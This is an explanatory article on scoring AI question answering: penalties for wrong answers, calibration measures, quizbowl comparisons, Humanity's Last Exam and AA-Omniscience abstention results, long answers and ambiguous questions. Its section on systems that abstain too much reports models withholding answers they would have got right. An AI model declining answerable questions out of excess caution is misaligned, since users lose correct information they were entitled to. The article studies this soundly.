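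Ravikumar accepts the result. If a mistake does as much harm as the penalty implies, and a model isn't right often enough to make up for it, a user is better off not asking that model. Scoring the model at a range of penalties shows where this point lies. On SimpleQA, o1-preview gave about 0.9 right answers for each wrong one, so at any penalty above that it would have scored better by not answering at all.

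Penalised scores can also fail to distinguish between models that do answer. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a system that gets 20 questions right and declines the other 80 scores 20, and so does one that gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Someone who can easily check answers would prefer the second system because it gives three times as many correct ones, but someone who has to act on an answer without checking it would prefer the first.

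Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, the system loses the point it earned plus the penalty, or 1 + *L* in total. On a 100-question test with three errors in the key, a system that answered everything correctly would have an accuracy of 97%, but with a penalty of 9 it would score 70. A system with less knowledge that happened to abstain on those three questions could score higher. Such errors are common enough to matter. Ravikumar cites a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions.

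## How well does a system's confidence match its accuracy?

A confidence threshold for answering works only if a system accurately estimates its chance of being right. Watson computed such an estimate for every candidate answer, and language models can supply one in several ways. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, researchers compare confidence with accuracy over many questions.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

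The usual method sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10, or 12 points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out. This system is overconfident at 90% confidence and underconfident at 30%, and both gaps add to the error. A variant, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging and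 then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In this example it is about 15 points.

The Brier score can be calculated without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a system gives three answers with confidences of 90%, 60% and 30%, and only the last is wrong. Its score is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.09. If the 90% answer is wrong too, the score rises to (0.9² + 0.4² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.35.

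A system can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If its true chance of being right is *q* and it reports *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A system that assigns 40% confidence to every answer and is right 40% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. Another system, also right on 40 of 100 questions, might assign 80% confidence to 40 answers and get 32 of them right, and assign 13% to the other 60 and get 8 right. Its calibration error is also practically zero, but a user could rely on the first group and check the rest. The Brier score separates the two systems, at 0.24 for the first and about 0.13 for the second.

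Researchers often measure this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system whose confidence is always 40% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the other system has an AUC of 0.83.

### How people do on trivia

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues used trivia to study confidence. They asked people general-knowledge questions, usually with two possible answers, and had them rate how sure they were from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Trivia suited this work because the questions had agreed answers and ranged from easy to nearly impossible.

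People were generally overconfident, most of all on questions so hard that they did little better than guessing. Their overconfidence shrank as their accuracy rose, and above about 80% accuracy they were often underconfident. The confidence scale explains part of this pattern. On two-option questions, the lowest confidence people can report is 50%, so someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident on average.

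The choice of questions also affects how well confidence matches accuracy. In 1991, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people had seemed overconfident because researchers picked too many questions with surprising answers, on which people's usually reliable hunches fail. When they asked people which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

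### Models against quiz players

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compares language models directly with people. It uses questions in the style of quizbowl, a team quiz in which the clues start hard and get easier, and players may interrupt at any point. One question starts with an artist who used a relative's genetic material to clone part of a man's body, and ends with a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. OpenAI's GPT-4o interrupted too early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while a human team waited, answered "Van Gogh self-portraits" and earned 10.

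Six experienced writers produced 243 questions. They could see how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 responded to each sentence and rewrote clues so that the model would fail until near the end of the question. Seventeen human teams then played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or the small open model Mistral 7B. Each model buzzed when its confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers had worked out these buzz points in advance.

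The best quarter of the human teams gave the most correct answers and often needed only half the clues. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed in with wrong answers much more often than people did, especially early in a question. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. For most of each question, the top models were more accurate than the weaker three quarters of the human players, yet those players had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot, but were quite bad at gauging" it.

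In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, players were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models' likelihood stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, players with the right answer became more likely to buzz, but the models became less likely.

Some of the models' poor judgment may come from the buzzing rule. The researchers set each model's threshold using older, easier questions, so a model could rank its answers sensibly and still buzz at the wrong time. In every subject, GPT-4 had a worse ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people did, while GPT-4o had a slightly better one. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results can't show how today's models compare with quiz players.

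Sung and colleagues also proposed a new score, CalScore, in which a confident mistake counts most when few human teams have found the answer. They reason that people are less likely to catch an error about something they don't know. But CalScore partly measures knowledge, so a model that got everything wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated but fall well short of the best score.

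### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It is less reliable for open questions, because a model may divide its probability between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" even though both names refer to the same author.

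To avoid this problem, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Kadavath and colleagues used this method in 2022. According to Steyvers and colleagues, that work helped establish that models have some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though the models tested are now several generations old. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses a similar method on the GRACE questions, but asks whether the clues so far are enough to establish the answer, which distinguishes a lucky early guess from one that the evidence supports.

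A model can also state its confidence as a percentage in its answer, which is the only method available to an ordinary chatbot user who asks once. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Wei and colleagues did this 100 times per question on SimpleQA and found that answers the model gave more often were more likely to be right.

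Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, so a model's token probabilities start out well calibrated on suitable questions. Later training, which rewards preferred or correct responses, can undo this. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after. The same kind of training can also make repeated answers agree too often, because a model rewarded only for correct answers does best by always giving its most likely answer, even if that answer has only a 40% chance of being right.

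The reliability of a model's stated confidence depends on whether training rewards honest estimates. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on mathematics with rewards for correct answers only. On one competition test, its calibration error fell from 0.330 to 0.223, but its accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 59% to 70.5%, so its stated confidence seems to have stayed the same.

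None of these methods is always best. On GRACE, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.224) than its token probabilities (0.353). For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had the higher error, at 0.693 compared with 0.397 for token probabilities. A report of a model's calibration therefore needs to specify which kind of confidence it used.

### Confidence on very hard questions

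*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of expert-level questions with short, fixed answers. About 41% are mathematics, but others ask for obscure facts, such as how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Models had to state their confidence in each answer. At the launch in January 2025, they got between 3.3% and 9.4% of the questions right. They were nearly always confident even when wrong, which led to RMS calibration errors of 82 to 93 points.

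Calibration errors have fallen since then. The first three rows of the table come from the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The next two give February 2026 figures from Scale AI, a company that helped build the test, as reproduced in the reference article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last two are the most accurate entries that list a calibration error on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026.

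| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96 |
| Highest accuracy, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |
| Second-highest accuracy, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |

The sum in the last column helps explain why the error fell. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its calibration error, so the sum of accuracy and calibration error is a rough upper limit on average confidence. If an overconfident model always states the same confidence, the sum equals that figure. GPT-4o and the most accurate model of late 2026 have almost the same sum. The newer model's error could therefore be 39 rather than GPT-4o's 89 simply because it got more questions right, while still stating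 about 94% confidence in every answer. The model in the last row must have been less confident, since its average confidence can't have been much above 67%.

Rising accuracy will continue to shrink calibration error whether or not models become more cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now correctly answers 80.2% of a refined set of 1,000 of these questions. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only about 20 points even if it claimed certainty on every answer.

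The test probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Its designers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it, much as the early psychologists favoured questions that catch people out. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The designers partly replicated this result and have since released a version that they continually correct. But these two problems couldn't plausibly account for calibration errors above 80 points, and they don't explain why models with similar accuracy in late 2026 differed so much in calibration.

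### Training a model to report its confidence

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn calibration as a separate skill. They first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by giving it a different confidence threshold and the matching penalty for mistakes with each question. This failed, as the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold and refused too many questions even when mistakes carried no penalty.

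They then had the model state a confidence *p* with each answer and calculated its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely. At each threshold *t*, the model answers if *p* is at least *t* and otherwise abstains. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. The average reward is 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its Brier score, so the model is rewarded both for being accurate and for reporting its confidence honestly.

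The training used only mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA, whose questions about names and dates have little in common with mathematics. The table gives their results, including a smoothed calibration error, which does not sort answers into fixed groups. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have earned if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for an accuracy of *a*.

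| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
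| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 | 0.246 |

After training on mathematics, the model had no more factual knowledge, but its calibration error on trivia fell by almost half. Its AUC also rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so it had become better at telling its few right answers from the rest. Lowering confidence equally on every answer could have reduced the calibration error, since nearly all the answers were wrong, but it would not have raised the AUC. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge.

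The model is still far from well calibrated. The researchers describe it as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but its calibration error was well above Grok's and matched only Gemini's, which was also poor. A model that is right 6% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.459, must still be far too confident in most of its answers.

The last column sets a low standard, though a model couldn't easily meet it in practice, because its accuracy on a test isn't known in advance. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 clearly beat it. For most of these 2025 models, overall accuracy on SimpleQA would have given a user a better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence that came with it.

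In another method, a second network learned during training to predict whether the model's answer would be right, and the researchers used its prediction as the confidence. This method had the lowest calibration error of all the systems they compared on a very hard mathematics test, 0.061, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.665. Good calibration on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

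### What readers take from an answer

Most users never see a model's probabilities and judge an answer by its wording, so even a model with well-calibrated internal confidence can mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues measured this effect in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw TriviaQA questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

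On the trivia questions, the model's internal confidence had an AUC of 0.781, while the participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.592, only slightly better than chance. The multiple-choice results were similar. People's estimates were much less well calibrated than the model's internal confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the model too much. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so participants saw more doubtful answers than they would in everyday use.

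In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. For the trivia questions, a typical long explanation had 95 words and a short one had 24. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. But the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all the models, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

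The researchers then estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it did, such as those for "I am not sure" answers when the model's confidence was low. In these ratings, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reused existing data rather than testing a model that adjusts its own wording, but the result suggests that some of the gap comes from how models phrase their answers.

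Better-placed trust didn't lead to better decisions on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Outside the experiment, someone who recognises a doubtful answer can look it up.

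## Do current systems hold back when they do not know?

A model can estimate its confidence well and still answer questions it should decline. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, measures whether models decline when they don't know.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. They wanted to test professional knowledge rather than trivia, but they kept the quiz format of one short answer per question. For example, one question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County).

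A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. For example, one question about "remoteness of damage" in contract law could have referred to many cases, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard, so, as with SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers doesn't show how often models are wrong in ordinary use.

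Models answer without search or documents. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say they don't know, because admitting that is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

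The grading is more lenient toward hedged answers than SimpleQA's, which ignores expressions of doubt. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as "not attempted", although Ginet is the right answer.

If a model gets *c* questions right, *p* partially right and *i* wrong, and abstains on *a*, then

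net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

### The first results

Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 were the only three of 36 models to score above zero at the launch. The table combines figures from the paper with the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus that Jackson and colleagues gave in their announcement. The last two columns and all the net scores except the first are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

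| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22% | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, but GPT-5 answered about half of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it was nearly as accurate and declined to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong.

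Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, but its answers were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's. Although it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer so few that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. The hallucination rate doesn't measure how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, which is what someone reading that answer wants to know.

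The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes the same 10 mistakes, but it now declines only 10 questions, so its hallucination rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

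The net score has a different weakness because a model can raise it a lot without becoming more willing to abstain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out shortly after the launch and scored 13, far ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the lead mainly to Gemini's accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. That puts its accuracy at about 53% and its wrong answers at about 40% of all questions. This implies a hallucination rate of around 85%, so when Gemini couldn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

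A model's size and general ability were not good predictors of whether it held back when it did not know. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, had a better net score than larger and generally more capable versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

### A year later

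In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

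By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrong. It abstained or was only partly right on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, was therefore about 57% (12/21), though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

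Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, it had an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These figures imply that it got about 4.5% of the questions wrong. The article also gives enough information to work out the results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

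The table shows how each model would score if a wrong answer lost 1 point, as in the published net score, and if it lost 9. Apart from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores, all figures are calculated from rounded numbers.

| Model, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
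| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 11% | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 30 |

Google's models changed most, going within a year from guessing at nearly everything they didn't know to rarely guessing. The new question set probably doesn't explain this, because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both have hallucination rates of 50% on the same questions. Developers can evidently build a leading model that holds back, though some have done so more than others.

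### Which model is better?

Fable wins easily with a penalty of 1, but with a penalty of 9 it scores below zero and Argon comes first. Rounding could move Fable's score at the higher penalty by about nine points either way, which is not enough to change the order.

Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7.5 more wrong ones, or 2.8 extra right answers for each extra mistake. Fable is the better choice if one mistake cancels out fewer than about 2.8 right answers, and Carbon is better if it cancels out more. Because these figures are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.7. The choice is therefore close for someone who wants at least 75% confidence in an answer, which means counting each mistake as cancelling out 3 right answers. Carbon is better for someone who needs 90%.

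The hallucination rates, 57% for Fable and 11% for Carbon, overstate the difference a user would notice. Of the questions each model answered, Fable got about 13% wrong and Carbon about 7%. Fable's hallucination rate is high partly because it answers so many questions correctly that few remain on which it could abstain.

However, the models' instructions don't state the penalty. A model told it would lose nine points for each mistake might decline more often, so the last column shows how the models behaved under one instruction, not the best they could do.

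Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, but it doesn't use the net score there. Accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points and Fable about 10.1, even though Fable leads by 13 on the net score. A system that never answered would earn 5 points, because its hallucination rate would be zero. The index therefore gives developers who want to rank high on it more reason to train models to abstain than the net score alone does.

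### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that knew everything would never need to abstain. But people also ask questions that can't be answered as they stand, however much the system knows. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models recognise such questions. It draws on 20 datasets, which include questions whose answers nobody knows, that leave out necessary information, that rest on false premises, or that ask for opinions or up-to-date information. Some are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed facts needed for the solution.

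In tests of 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Reasoning training made models worse at it, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers most. Besides the lack of any reward for declining, one plausible explanation is that nearly all the training problems have solutions. When a problem is missing a number, a model may supply a likely value and carry on.

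A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, so some of their failures to abstain came from how they were set up. But Kirichenko and colleagues did not think the instruction fixed the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

These results concern models from 2025 and earlier, and Google's progress on AA-Omniscience shows how fast abstention can change. They are still a reason not to read too much into a low hallucination rate on factual questions. A model that always recognises when it can't recall a fact, such as a detail of an obscure court case, could still fail to notice that a mathematics problem is missing a number, and so answer when it should decline.

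Restraint can also vary between subjects within a single benchmark. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These scores combine knowledge with restraint, so they don't show how much each contributed. But a hospital that chose a model by its overall rank could have missed the best one for medical questions. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources were from English-speaking countries, so the results may not hold for other languages or legal systems.

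### Long answers

Abstaining on a quiz question is simple because the model either gives one fact or withholds it. A biography requires dozens of facts, and the model may get most of them right. If it refuses the whole request, it avoids mistakes but also withholds the facts it would have gotten right.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on five sets of requests for long answers. They used VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against search results. Precision, *P*, is the share of claims that the search results support. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected in a good answer, capped at 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or zero if no claims are supported.

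Suppose a good biography should have 20 correct claims, and a model writes one with 20 claims, of which 14 are correct. Both *P* and *R* are 0.7, so the score is 0.7. If the model refuses, it scores zero. If it leaves out five doubtful claims, one of which was correct, 13 of the remaining 15 claims are correct. *P* rises to 0.87 and *R* falls to 0.65, for a score of 0.74.

The researchers compared models trained to abstain with models trained to leave out doubtful claims. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the five sets.

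| Model | Before this training | Trained to abstain | Trained to leave out doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Training models to abstain lowered every score, in two cases by more than half. This doesn't mean that the models made more false claims, because VeriScore gives a refusal zero and penalizes a false claim only by lowering precision. A model that refuses often will therefore score badly. If Qwen3-8B had refused 54% of the requests and answered the rest as well as before, its score would have fallen by about as much as it did. A refusal might still be better for someone who would be seriously harmed by one false statement in a biography.

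The more successful training works on the model's reasoning before it answers. Luo and colleagues had each model reason about a request, then checked each step against search results and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's answer to remove or soften whatever rested on unreliable steps. They trained the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers to teach it to label its own steps and write its answer accordingly. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the average factuality score rose from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the answers introduced nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

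The gains are modest for the Qwen models (3 to 6 points) and larger for Llama. They may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used VeriScore both to label the training data and to score the results. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and a larger model trained to abstain might refuse less often. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that declining whole questions, which works well on a quiz, suits long answers, where a model needs to decide claim by claim whether to hold back.

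### When a system abstains too much

Even with short questions, a system can be too cautious. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests only 1.7 billion parameters, with the third-lowest hallucination rate on its leaderboard, 8%. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that most of a model's answers are right. A model that answered only 5% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8% would get 7.6% of the questions wrong (8% of the other 95%), so most of its answers would be false.

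The published results also don't show whether a model abstained because it lacked the answer or because it was too cautious to give it. Researchers can find out by making the model answer the questions it declined. Kalai and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The model at first declined about 63% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about six points when the researchers told it to guess. It had therefore withheld roughly one right answer for every eleven questions it declined, which seems reasonable because it also avoided ten wrong guesses. If half of the forced answers had been right, the model would have been too cautious for many users.

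Jackson and colleagues accept that their penalty may be too harsh and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of zero. Models would have less reason to hold back, because answering would raise their expected score whenever they had more than a 33% chance of being right. The scoring would therefore reward some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

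How much an abstention costs depends on what happens next. If a user has nowhere else to look, Carbon's silence on more than a third of the questions is a serious drawback. But many systems can search the web, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a cautious model suits such a system because its abstentions show when a search is needed. Suppose a system searches only when the model gives no full answer, and the search finds the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. With the figures above, a system built on Carbon would get about 92 of 100 questions right, and one built on Fable about 87, because a search can't correct the 12 questions that Fable has already answered wrongly. Carbon would come out ahead as long as the search succeeded more than about 74% of the time. (This assumes that a search works equally well for both models, although the questions that defeat Fable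 may be harder to look up.)

Searching can't fully make up for a model's lack of knowledge. As Jackson and colleagues note, the model has to know what to search for. Someone who asks about an "MCP" server means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but a model that had never heard of it might search for "Multi Client Persistence". Being able to abstain wouldn't help, because the model would not realise that it had misunderstood the question.

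## How do people's own questions differ from quiz questions?

People asking their own questions don't know the answer, so they often can't see how the question could be misread. Someone who asks about an "MCP" server, for example, knows what they mean, but the question alone may not make it clear. A quiz author already knows the answer and can reword the question until only that answer fits.

Quiz authors also get complaints from players. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe a quizbowl question about Gregory House, a television doctor who lives at number 221B. The question starts by warning players that he is not Sherlock Holmes. Style guides tell writers to say whether a date needs a day, a month or only a year. If a contestant still objects to a ruling, judges can accept another answer, as they did on *Jeopardy!* when a contestant said "endoscope" and the official answer was a narrower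 term.

### Questions with several answers

Unlike quiz questions, the questions people type into a search engine have no editor to remove ambiguity. A Natural Questions query about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics could refer to the women's team or even to field hockey, but the answer key covers only men's ice hockey. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object that such a key rewards systems that happen to share the benchmark's assumptions.

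Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, measured how often people's questions have more than one plausible answer. They paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 Google queries from Natural Questions. In the development set, where two people researched each query and a third checked their work, 51% of queries had more than one answer. In the test set, which contains more difficult questions, 56% did. These were the queries most like quiz questions, since earlier annotators had found a short answer to each.

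The table shows how the researchers classified a sample of 100 questions. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can be ambiguous in several ways.

| What is unclear | Share | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* | 5 (informally) or 7 (legally) |
| Which details count | 27% | The number of episodes in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* | 25, or 26 with a separately released episode |
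| Which person or thing | 23% | Clay Matthews's career total of sacks in American football | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | Hillsong Live (the group) or Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
| Which point in time | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out | A different date each year |
| Which of two questions | 3% | The British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

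The "over half" figure probably overstates how often a single answer would mislead anyone. One query asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, and most people who ask presumably want the second date. The two Clay Matthews totals are a more serious problem, because a fan of one player would get the other's record.

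That question also looks clear to anyone who has heard of only one of the two players. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that shows in the wording, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that readers notice only if they know the subject. The people who worked for Min and colleagues usually had to make several searches and read several pages to be sure how many answers there were.

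Researchers disagree about what a system should do when it notices an ambiguity. Min and colleagues want it to list every plausible answer, each paired with a reworded question that it answers. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking the user what they meant, and provides clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous queries. A clarifying question keeps the final answer shorter than a list would, but the user has to send another message to get it. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a list or a clarifying question.

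### Questions that assume something false

People also make false assumptions in their questions, especially on subjects they don't know well. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) estimated how often this happens on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question with its most popular reply. They discarded questions that were subjective or relied too much on personal experience, then judged whether the reply corrected something the asker had assumed. Of the remaining 8,466 questions, 26% contained a false premise.

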